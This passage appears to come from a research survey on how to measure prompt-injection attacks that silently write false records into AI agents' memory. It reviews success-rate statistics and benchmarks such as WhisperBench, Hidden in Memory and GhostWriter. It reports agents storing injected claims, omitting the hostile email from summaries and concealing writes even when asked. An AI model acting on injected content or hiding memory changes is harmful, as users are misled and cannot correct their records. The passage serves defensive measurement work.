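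A tester therefore can't work out the success rate for 100 tries from the rate for one, and needs to measure both. The two can look very different even for the same data. Anthropic tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, giving the attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in 14% of scenarios. Against Opus 5, five attempts succeeded (0.18%), all in one scenario (7%). Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 by attempts and better by scenarios, though, as Anthropic says, the difference between 0.07% and 0.18% could be noise.

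A published success rate may be per attack even when the attacker gets many attempts. On its page about defences for browser agents, Anthropic describes an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, but it reports the share of individual attacks encountered by the model that succeeded. That share was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 100 attempts is probably much higher.

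Each repeated attempt also risks triggering a warning. In the earlier example, 12% of attempts changed Mara's memory silently and 53% led to a warning. If she ignored every warning, ten independent attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one silent alteration. If she blocked the sender after the first warning, the chance of a silent alteration before then would be about 18% (12 / (12 + 53)), and sending more emails would hardly raise it. So even warnings on failed attempts can greatly reduce a persistent attacker's chance of success if the user acts on them.

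### Resetting the memory

All these formulas assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. An agent with persistent memory breaks that assumption unless the tester restores the starting memory before each attempt.

Repeated attempts can give a misleading success rate if the tester doesn't reset the memory between them. Suppose each email has a 20% chance of adding the false Thursday appointment to Mara's memory, where it then stays, and the tester sends 100 emails without a reset. If the tester counts an attempt as a success when the memory has changed, the rate will be about 1 in 100, because only the first successful email changes anything. If the tester instead checks after each email whether the false record is present, the rate will be about 96 in 100, because the record usually arrives within the first few emails and is still there at every later check.

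A failed attempt can affect later ones more subtly. The agent may save a note that someone mentioned Thursday, and may then treat the next email as confirmation. It may also store a warning about the sender, which would make later attacks less likely to work but might also lead it to reject a genuine update.

A reset has to cover everything the agent carries from one session to the next, including its notes, the search index, background summaries and any past conversations it can search. If a background program is still running when the tester restores the files, it may write the results of the last attempt into the memory for the next one. If a hosted product doesn't let testers restore a saved copy, a fresh account for each attempt may be the closest substitute.

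| | Reset design | Cumulative design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting memory | The same saved copy for every attempt | Whatever the previous attempt left behind |
| What it measures | The chance that one attempt works on a known memory | How a memory changes over a series of attempts |
| Unit to count | The attempt | The whole series |
| Main weakness | Misses effects that build up | Needs many more attempts |

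Real agents don't reset themselves, so a cumulative test can be the more realistic of the two. The tester has to repeat the whole series from the same starting memory and count each series as one result. Ten series of ten emails use 100 attempts but provide only ten independent results. If none of the series ends with a false record, the upper bound is 26% per series. The 3% bound doesn't apply because it assumes 100 independent attempts.

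The attacker may also keep a memory across tasks. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attacker on agents that operate a computer. Each task had a defined starting environment, but the attacker saved lessons from its failures and used them on every later task. It was therefore better prepared for later tasks than for earlier ones, and a different task order might have changed the result.

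### Stopping at the first success

Many testers save money by stopping work on a target once an attack succeeds. This works if the aim is to find the share of targets on which an attack succeeds within the allowed number of attempts. Xiong and colleagues did this, with up to ten attempts per case, and reported the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded.

A tester who uses the same data to estimate the chance of success per attempt can get too high a figure. Suppose the true chance is 20% and the tester stops at the first success or after ten failures. A success on the first attempt gives a rate of 100%, a success on the second gives 50%, and so on. Over many targets, these rates average 39%, nearly twice the true value.

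Dividing total successes by total attempts fixes this error if every target is equally hard. If some targets are harder than others, it creates the opposite error and gives a rate that is too low, because the tester leaves the easy targets early and spends most of the attempts on the hard ones. For the mixture of easy and hard records above, the pooled rate would be only 11%, although the average chance of success on a single try is 26%. Testers can avoid both errors by counting only the first attempt on each target or by making the full number of attempts on every target.

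Stopping early also loses information about the agent's other behaviour. A tester who stops after one silent alteration doesn't learn whether the agent would have warned the user about the next attack or contradicted itself once its memory contained two false records.

If testers keep adding attempts until one works, they will eventually succeed against any agent that isn't perfect. They should set the number of attempts and the stopping rule before they start, and publish both.

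### What fixed probes miss

Fixed probes are written before testing and don't change. Every agent gets the same test, so comparisons are fair and other researchers can repeat them. But the results apply only to attacks like those probes, and developers can train their models to resist them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that these tests no longer show much difference between a good model and a better one. OpenAI responded by training a separate model to look for new weaknesses.

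Xiong and colleagues used 50 cases to compare an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach after seeing what failed, with the fixed, hand-written injection from an existing benchmark. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harm and also finished the user's task. The fixed injection succeeded in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The adaptive attacker, with up to ten attempts, succeeded in 24% and 28%, respectively.

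Some of that gap may come from the extra tries. Benchmarks with fixed injections usually run the agent once per case, as Xiong and colleagues note. A probe with a 4% chance of success on each of ten independent tries would succeed at least once in 34% of cases, more than the adaptive attacker managed on Opus 4.8. The true figure would be lower because reruns of the same text aren't independent, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition.

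Another of their experiments gives better evidence that preparation helps. The researchers stopped the attacker from learning anything new and tested it on 50 fresh cases, with and without the lessons it had already collected. The lessons raised its success rate by 8 to 20 percentage points.

Anthropic's coding test shows how much an attacker's preparation can matter. Gray Swan built a stronger version of the attacker, Shade, by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. With no extra detector screening what the agent read, the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The older version succeeded in 27 of the scenarios, and the new one in all 40.

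The ranking of models also changed. Opus 5 resisted the older attacker better than Fable 5.1, which had an attack success rate of 9.26%, but did much worse than Fable 5.1 against the new attacker, where Fable 5.1's rate was 56.87%. However, these Fable 5.1 figures mostly describe the older Opus 4.8, which may answer when a safety classifier (a program that screens for risky requests) blocks a request to Fable 5.1. In the second test, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests aren't a random sample, because the classifier determined which ones Fable 5.1 answered.

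Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact deployment and risks detection with every try. That is a good reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But anyone can install a widely sold agent and rehearse attacks on it without alerting the victim. An attacker who targets memory would find it harder to copy what the victim's agent has already stored.

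Human attackers also adapt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These rates include people's early experiments as well as their polished attacks, so the 0.5% rate doesn't measure a skilled person's chance of succeeding after a day's work. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, so practicing on a robust model can help someone attack other models.

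The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and warned that this was no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The formula for zero successes gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, but only for more attempts of the same kind.

### Developers' figures by number of tries

Few developers publish attack success rates for more than one number of attempts. In a June 2026 comparison of four companies, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic did so. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on its connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results, and Meta had a test with 97 fixed tasks.

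The table therefore covers only Claude models. Its last column applies the formula for independent tries to the rate for one try.

| Model | Test | One try | More tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
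| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 figures | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% within 10, 4.8% within 15 | 3.9%, 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% within 10, 1.0% within 15 | 0.7%, 1.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a coding environment, the same model had no successes in 200 attempts. The 78.6% and 57.1% rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later test of this kind used 14 scenarios. If this test did too, the 95% interval around 78.6% runs from 52% to 92%, regardless of how many attempts the attacker made at each scenario.

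The benchmark in the last two rows has 37 scenarios and a fixed set of 1,804 strong attacks, which Gray Swan selected from its public competitions because they worked on several models. The Fable 5.1 figures rest on five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07% before rounding. At rates this low, the formula roughly multiplies the rate by the number of tries, so the figure for 15 tries gives almost no information beyond those five successes. Most of the risk was in operating a computer through its screen, where the rate within 15 tries was 4.1%. Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 tries, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

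Comparing figures across system cards is risky even when the benchmark has the same name. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Opus 5 at its release, and Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. The benchmark report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks between those dates, so the increase doesn't show that the model became less safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews a system card that again covers prompt injection.

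The attacks in Gray Swan's current benchmark aim at immediate harm, such as stealing data, deleting files or making payments. An agent that refuses to send money to a stranger might still save a false appointment, so a tester can't use the benchmark's attack success rates in place of measuring how often attacks change the agent's memory.

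## Experiments on silent writes through email and documents

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published WhisperBench, a benchmark for measuring silent memory writes. Much like the probe about Mara's dentist, it places a hostile email in one session and a question in a later one.

### The WhisperBench test

WhisperBench has 108 cases. Each includes an inbox with several harmless emails and one hostile email, a false claim that the attacker wants the agent to store, a question for a later session, and a scale for scoring the answer. The claims are about facts or preferences that could affect health and safety, money, the accuracy of information, cybersecurity or daily operations. One claim overstates the user's daily transfer limit.

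A real mail server delivers the emails, and the agent fetches them with an ordinary mail tool, whereas MPBench gave agents hostile emails in a labelled block. The test begins with the email already in the inbox, so it doesn't measure how many attacks a spam filter would stop.

The agent can process the inbox in two ways. In a foreground run, the user asks for a summary and reads the reply. In a background run, a scheduler starts the agent while the user is away, and the user normally gets a message only if something needs attention. After either run, the tester opens a new session and asks the question.

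Zhang and colleagues report four rates, all as shares of the total number of attempts:

- The injection rate is the share in which the agent stores the false claim (the write rate, in the terms used above).
- The stealth rate is the share in which the visible reply gives nothing away.
- The effect rate is the share in which the later answer treats the claim as true, with a score of at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4.
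- The joint rate is the share in which all three happen.

The effect rate is high partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They began with 200 candidates, put each false claim directly into the memory of an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and asked the later question. They kept only the 108 cases (54%) in which the claim changed the agent's behaviour as intended. This makes sense for a study of delivery and secrecy, since a claim that changes nothing would waste an attempt, but a benchmark with all 200 cases would probably have a much lower effect rate. Some of the discarded cases may have had a poor question rather than a harmless claim.

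### Simple and trained attacks

The researchers first tried five kinds of hand-written email that openly tell the agent to store the claim. On GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of them produced a false record in 56 cases, in either kind of run. But the plainest of the five achieved all three aims in 25.0% of background runs on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 78.6% on Grok 4.1 Fast.

They then trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write the attack emails. They trained it against a stand-in agent on 52 of the 108 cases and tested it on the other 56. In each case, the attacker sends the victim's agent one email and gets no feedback from it. The table gives the results for four of the six models.

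| Model | Run | Injection | Stealth | Effect | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Background | 96.4% | 87.5% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Foreground | 96.4% | 51.8% | 85.7% | 42.9% |
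| MiniMax-M2.5 | Background | 94.6% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Foreground | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

A tester who used only the hand-written emails would have reported that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 were safe. Fifty-six cases are enough to show that neither model is safe against the trained emails, though the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Sonnet 4.6's rate of 71.4% runs from 59% to 82%.

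The comparison between those two models is less reliable because some of the gap may come from the software. GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw, while Sonnet 4.6 ran in an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit. The judging is also a weakness because the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored MemGhost's emails during training and judged the final results. MemGhost may have learned to get high scores from that model as well as to fool the agent.

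The researchers also tested the attack on other software, again with GPT-5.4 as the model. In background runs, the joint rate was 80.4% on the agent NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues had found a wide gap between OpenClaw and Hermes with weaker attacks. The trained emails, however, got into nearly every memory, which leaves little room for a gap.

### Why the rates can't be multiplied

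For GPT-5.4 in the foreground, the injection, stealth and effect rates are 94.6%, 82.1% and 87.5%. The joint rate is 75%, higher than the 68% obtained by multiplying the three rates, because success at the different stages is correlated.

Much of the gap arises because a claim normally has to be in memory before it can affect a later answer. The effect rate covers all 56 attempts, so it already accounts for failed writes, and multiplying it by the injection rate counts them twice. Multiplying only the stealth and effect rates gives 72%. The remaining difference from 75% is about two attempts, which could easily be chance.

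The same mistake would be far more serious on Sonnet 4.6, where the product of the three foreground rates is 13% but the joint rate is 48.2% (27 of 56 attempts). In at least 25 of the other 29 attempts, the agent did not store the claim and mentioned the email, so partial success was rare.

### What counts as stealth

An attempt fails on stealth if a warning or save notice appears, or if the reply repeats the false claim or describes the email's content.

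The last condition is stricter than the definition of silent alteration used here. Suppose the agent tells Mara that someone has emailed about an appointment on Thursday but doesn't mention that it has changed her record. This is a silent alteration because Mara doesn't know about the write, but WhisperBench counts it as a failure of stealth. To meet the condition, the agent has to leave the hostile email out of the summary the user asked for. In one run that the researchers illustrate, the agent summarised only the other three emails and wrote the false claim into the user's profile.

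In another respect, the test is lenient. The judge accepts vague phrases such as "noted" or "storing it now" as long as the agent doesn't name its memory, even though some users would ask what the agent was storing.

The stealth test also doesn't check whether the agent saved anything to memory. An attempt passes even if the agent skips the hostile email without comment and saves nothing. On GPT-5.4, some of the hand-written emails had stealth rates of 20% to 25% but never caused a write. A stealth rate alone therefore doesn't measure how often memory was silently changed.

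Background runs are generally easier for the attacker because the user has less to read. OpenClaw discards short acknowledgements from these runs, which could have skewed the results, so the researchers judged the agent's text even where the software might have hidden it.

MiniMax-M2.5 had by far the lowest stealth rate in the foreground, although it stored nearly every claim. Its replies were longer, and the researchers found that the model was writing out its reasoning where the user could see it. This flaw accidentally gave users some protection. Zhang and colleagues reasonably worry that silent writes will become harder to notice as developers train agents to work without commentary.

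### Asking the agent to report its actions

Zhang and colleagues repeated the foreground runs with one sentence added to the user's request, telling the agent to say what it had checked and what it had done.

| Set-up | Injection, before → after | Stealth, before → after | All three, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% → 67.9% | 82.1% → 7.1% | 75.0% → 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% → 87.5% | 58.9% → 5.4% | 51.8% → 3.6% |
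| Claude Code toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% → 94.6% | 80.4% → 25.0% | 71.4% → 19.6% |
| Claude Code toolkit, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% → 33.9% | 51.8% → 23.2% | 48.2% → 23.2% |

On OpenClaw, the one-sentence request cut the joint rate from 42 of 56 attempts to one, almost entirely because the agent no longer kept the write hidden from the user. The agent still stored the false claim in 38 attempts, and the claim still affected the later answer in 27. The request therefore gives the user a chance to undo the damage, but only if the user reads the report and acts on it.

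The fall in stealth may also overstate how often the agent admitted the write. An agent that has to say what it checked will naturally describe the emails. Some replies may therefore have failed the stealth test because they described the hostile email, even though they didn't mention the change to memory. A tester who wants to know whether the request exposes silent changes to memory should count the replies that mention the saved record.

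Sonnet 4.6 was the most worrying of the four models. After the extra sentence, it stored the claim in 19 attempts, and in 13 of those its reply revealed nothing about the attack, even though the user had asked directly. None of its other replies passed the stealth test, so a report from this model that left out the hostile email was a sign that the attack had worked.

The researchers tested only foreground runs. A user could put the same request into the standing instructions for background checks, but the reports would soon pile up unread.

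### Documents and the choice of memory writer

Two months before WhisperBench, Pulipaka and colleagues tested the same kind of attack in *Hidden in Memory*, using documents instead of inboxes. The study has 700 pairs, each with a document and a false claim about the user. The documents come from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, program code, patents and emails. In every attempt, the user asks an ordinary question about a document whose text contains the attack.

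In 500 pairs, the claim is about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances, such as a favourite brand or a debt. In the other 200, the claim is about how the user wants work done, and an agent that followed it would take a harmful action, such as copying backups to an outsider's server.

The study compares both kinds of memory writer: the model itself and a separate program that runs after the model replies. The table shows how often each stored the false claim.

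| Model | Preferences and beliefs: model writes | Preferences and beliefs: separate program | Actions: model writes | Actions: separate program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
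| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

(The text of the paper gives 82.2% for DeepSeek V4-Pro in the first column. The figure here is from its table, and the number of failed writes that the researchers report fits it better.)

The separate program lowered the write rate for every model and both kinds of claim because it could read only the user's question and the model's reply, not the document. The false claim could therefore reach memory only if the model first repeated it in some form. A successful write thus left a trace in the reply, although the user might not realise that anything had been saved.

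Separation alone doesn't provide the protection, because a separate program that received the whole session, including every web page and email, would also receive the hostile text.

The write rate also depends heavily on which model the program runs. Pulipaka and colleagues tried five small models as the memory writer on a sample of 70 documents. Averaged over the six main models, the write rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rates in the table come from a program running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so separate writers could have looked considerably safer with another model. The comparison doesn't show whether the models that wrote less often would also have missed facts worth keeping.

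Even when the model writes its own memory, the write rate depends partly on how documents and memory are presented to it. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything when the researchers imitated ChatGPT's format, but less when they imitated Claude's or Gemini's. Sonnet 4.6 was fairly resistant to the action claims in every imitation, which suggests that its training is partly responsible. The imitations are inexact because the researchers reconstructed them partly from leaked system prompts.

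All of the rates above come from one attack pattern, which the researchers reused with every claim. The 700 pairs are a good sample of documents and claims, but not of attacks. The researchers also ran an older attack on the same pairs, which wrote preferences and beliefs to GPT-5.5's memory in 4.2% of attempts and to Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 62.4%. Judged by that attack alone, GPT-5.5 was much safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the newer attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 almost every time.

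### Rewriting before storage

The separate program that saves an agent's memories usually rewrites them, which might damage an injected claim. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) compared memory systems that rewrite incoming text with systems that keep it mostly unchanged. Their attack, GhostWriter, reaches a simulated office assistant through an email or a calendar invitation. They wrote 16 scenarios and tried each five times on five memory systems and four models. Before each scenario, they reset the memory to a copy containing five days of ordinary office work.

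The assistant stored the hostile content in about 98% of attempts. This is higher than most of the rates in *Hidden in Memory*, but the figures measure different things. These memory systems routinely save incoming messages, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade a model that the message is worth keeping.

Three of the five systems stored the attacker's content every time. The exceptions were Mem0, which extracts facts from the text, and ExpeL, which turns finished tasks into examples for later ones. Torres and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewriting these two systems do, which didn't always preserve the attacker's content. The effect was small, since the average storage rate over all five systems was 98%, so Mem0 and ExpeL must have averaged about 95%.

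Rewriting had a larger effect on retrieval. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, searches found the stored claim about 94% of the time. Rates were lower for Mem0 and ExpeL, falling as far as 57% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 65% with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attribute this to these two models rewriting the emails less accurately, so that the saved version no longer matched the user's later request. If so, the inaccuracy that provided protection would presumably affect Mara's real appointments too.

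The memory system still affected whether the attack worked after the agent had retrieved a claim. The attack changed the assistant's behaviour in about 60% of attempts overall, but in 28% to 63% on ExpeL, depending on the model. ExpeL presents memories as examples of past work, which a model may treat as less binding than facts. Ordinary prompt injection worked 92% of the time on ExpeL, the highest rate of any system, and almost never on most of the others.

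The five systems differ in many ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of rewriting. The WhisperBench results are another reason not to rely on rewriting. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory files of OpenClaw and Hermes with Mem0, MemGhost's joint rate in background runs was 85.7% on both, close to the rates with the original files.

### Related and unrelated requests

In WhisperBench, the false claim is always relevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested unrelated requests, using the fixed set of false memories described earlier. The ranges below cover the six models when a language model chose which memories to retrieve.

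| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and beliefs: retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Preferences and beliefs: used after retrieval | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Actions: retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Actions: used after retrieval | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A false preference in a model's memory rarely affects its answers until the user raises a related subject. A model that has stored a false brand preference will probably ignore it when the user asks about tax, but may well recommend the brand when the user asks for help with shopping. Following the memory then looks like good service, and the model can't tell from the request that the preference is false.

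False action memories spread further, partly because of how memory systems search. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search that returned the five memories closest in meaning to a request, from a store of 40 to 60. It retrieved the false action memory for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests, but false preferences for only 3% to 6%. The action memories matched so often because they are phrased as instructions for work, as is almost any task that a user gives an agent.

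The paper estimates that with this kind of search, an attack could succeed end to end on as many as 27.5% of unrelated tasks, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That estimate is probably much too high. It relies on a use rate calculated from only 12 retrieved memories, and when the researchers put every memory into the context window, which also guarantees retrieval, the end-to-end rate for the same model and tasks was 7.0%.

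Memories that would leak private data were among the hardest to get an agent to store. Sonnet 4.6, for example, stored 1 in 675 attempts across all the attacks and defences. Once these memories were in context, though, every model followed them more often than any other action memories, in 44.4% to 66.7% of tasks. Models seem less likely to act on such an instruction in a stranger's document than in their own notes, which is a good reason to check memories when they are written.

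GPT-5.4's results show how much the choice of cases can affect the measured rate at which a model uses false memories. In WhisperBench's background runs, GPT-5.4 stored 54 false claims, and 49 attempts had the intended effect. In *Hidden in Memory*, it used false preferences and beliefs in only 42% of related conversations. The studies used different claims and questions, but WhisperBench had also removed every case in which a planted claim failed to influence GPT-5.4.

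### Refusing and ignoring

Failed writes also differ in what the user learns from them. When an attack on preferences or beliefs failed, Sonnet 4.6 often refused openly, but GPT-5.5 almost never did. Most of the models refused openly more often with action claims.

| Model | Failed writes of action claims | Refused openly | Ignored silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 198 | 3.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 197 | 2.0% | 97.5% |
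| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 387 | 61.2% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 187 | 3.2% | 95.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 153 | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 103 | 14.6% | 73.8% |

(In the remaining cases, the model repeated the claim as if it were true but saved nothing.)

As before, the model controlled its own memory and had no added defence. In some of its refusals, Sonnet 4.6 also offered to save the information if the user asked directly.

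### Defences before, during and after reading

The easiest defence to add is a better prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on models that control their own memory. Simple hardening adds a few lines telling the model not to save anything based on a document alone. Optimised hardening replaces those lines with a longer set of rules, which an automated search improved over many rounds. Marking puts labels around the document to show that it is untrusted and adds a reminder after it. The last version combines simple hardening with marking. The table shows how often the model still stored a false preference or belief.

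| Model | No defence | Simple hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Simple hardening and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% | 0.4% | 78.8% | 68.2% |

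The same few lines stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro and hardly any on GPT-5.4, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will protect another. Optimised hardening looks like the clear winner, but the search had improved its rules partly by testing them against this very attack. Against an attack prepared with knowledge of the defence, the write rate under optimised hardening rose to 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6 and 25.2% on DeepSeek V4-Pro, while it stayed at zero on Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (The DeepSeek figure is again from the table; the text gives 21.8%.)

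A less obvious drawback of optimised hardening is that its final rules tell the model to answer the user's question without mentioning the injection. The search rewarded rules only for correct decisions about saving, so it did not reward warning the user. A developer who adopted these rules might reduce silent alterations but also lower the flagging rate, and users would not know that someone was sending them hostile documents.

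A scanner can check a document before the agent reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several models with openly available weights as scanners. Each had to detect whether a document contained injected instructions and mark where they began and ended, so that the system could remove only those instructions. The best, Gemma 4 26B, detected at least 99.9% of the attacks and located at least 95.5% of them. A much smaller Gemma model located only 34% to 47%. None of the scanners flagged a clean document.

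These figures are excellent, but the task was fairly easy. The injected text came from 20 templates, most of which openly tell the reader to do something, and the clean documents contained little that looked suspicious. Torres and colleagues found that phrasing strongly affects detection. When they asked a ChatGPT model to look for injections, it detected 85% of GhostWriter messages written as orders, but only 6% of those written as descriptions or polite requests.

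A third approach uses the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces as it reads. A small classifier called an activation probe learns to tell from these numbers whether the model is reading a poisoned document. ("Probe" here does not mean a test input.) Pulipaka and colleagues trained such classifiers on 125 documents, with and without an attack. They report AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best single-layer classifiers scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on six models.

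This suggests that a model's activations reflect something unusual about an injected instruction even when the model obeys it. But the method is not yet a practical detector. AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier would raise at a given threshold. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so the researchers used open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families rather than the six models they had attacked. A classifier trained on one model was useless on another until the researchers mathematically aligned the two models' activations. It then scored 0.74 to 0.85.

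Existing injection defences did worse against email. Zhang and colleagues tested defences that work at the input, in the model and by reviewing the agent's actions, and MemGhost's messages got past most of them.

Torres and colleagues built a defence, AM-Sentry, that uses a language model to assess each record before the agent saves it. It can also check records again when the agent retrieves them. The loosest version checks only whether a record would be useful later. It let through about 80% of the hostile records with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, which is unsurprising, since a false appointment looks just as useful as a real one. The strictest version also checks who sent the information, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could redirect the agent's behaviour.

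The strictest version reduced writes to an average of 15% with three of the four models, but still let through 77% with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check at retrieval brought the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% for the three stronger models and 20% for Llama.

This protection made the assistant's answers only slightly less accurate in a simulated working week in which deadlines moved and contact details changed. However, the attackers in this study didn't know about AM-Sentry, and the results for optimised hardening show how much difference such knowledge can make.

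### A check on live products

Most of these experiments used imitations of commercial products, so Pulipaka and colleagues repeated some of their attacks by hand on the real websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude with Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25, and Kimi-K2.6 in 22 of 25.

The researchers chose these 25 attacks from those that had already succeeded in the laboratory. The results are good evidence that laboratory successes carry over to the real product, but they don't estimate how often an attack on the product would succeed. The difference is large for Sonnet 4.6, which stored 64.2% of false preferences and beliefs and 6.5% of false action memories in the main experiment. The 96% on the live site leaves out all the attacks it had resisted. To estimate a rate for the product, the researchers would have had to draw the 25 attacks at random from all 700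 pairs, including the failures.

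## Experiments that vary what the memory already holds

Most of the write rates so far, including those from Zhang and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues, count a success whenever a false record reaches memory, whatever the memory held before. But adding a record is different from changing one. If Mara's agent knows nothing about her dentist, an attacker only has to get "Thursday" into memory. If the agent already has the Tuesday record, the attack succeeds only if the agent replaces that record, or keeps both and later relies on the wrong one. A test that starts from an empty memory covers only the first situation.

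### A chatbot that remembered misinformation

In *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested BlenderBot 2, a research chatbot from Facebook. A separate program read each message and saved either a short summary or nothing. The program was trained on conversations in which people talked about themselves, so it mostly saved personal details. It saved something from 5% of 7,178 posts and headlines about COVID-19, but from 93% when the researchers attached an unrelated personal remark to each one.

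The program might have saved only the personal remark, so the researchers paired 15 false claims with 10 personal statements and checked what it saved from the 150 messages. Every message produced a memory, and 114 of the memories (76%) contained the misinformation. Whether the program saved the misinformation depended mostly on the claim. It saved six of the claims every time and one claim, about climate change, not at all.

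The researchers then tested whether the bot would repeat the 114 false memories. After each injection they added 60 to 70 memories of small talk and asked a question about the topic. Using its memory alone, the bot gave the misinformation in 59.4% of replies, compared with 13.3% in control conversations without the injection. When it could also search the internet, the figures were 50.8% and 20.3%. (The paper describes the first gap as "445% more often", but the bot gave the misinformation 4.45 times as often, which is 345% more.)

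The control runs show that the false memories caused most of these replies, but the other memories competed little with them. The store held five copies of each false memory and the bot retrieved five memories at a time, so the copies could fill every place. The small talk was also about other subjects. Only what the model had learned in training could contradict the false memories, and its effect depended on the question. Using memory alone, the bot gave the misinformation in 84% of replies to an open question about Area 51, but in only 4% when asked whether the base contained aliens.

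### Reaching a shared memory through ordinary queries

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested their attack, MINJA, on three agents. One shops on a simulated website, one looks up patients in hospital databases, and one answers multiple-choice exam questions. Each agent saves its past tasks with its reasoning. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves three to five similar tasks as worked examples.

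The attacker is an ordinary user who can send queries and read the answers, but can't edit the memory or anyone else's queries. The attack depends on all users sharing one memory, so to attack an agent that served only Mara, the attacker would first have to get into her account.

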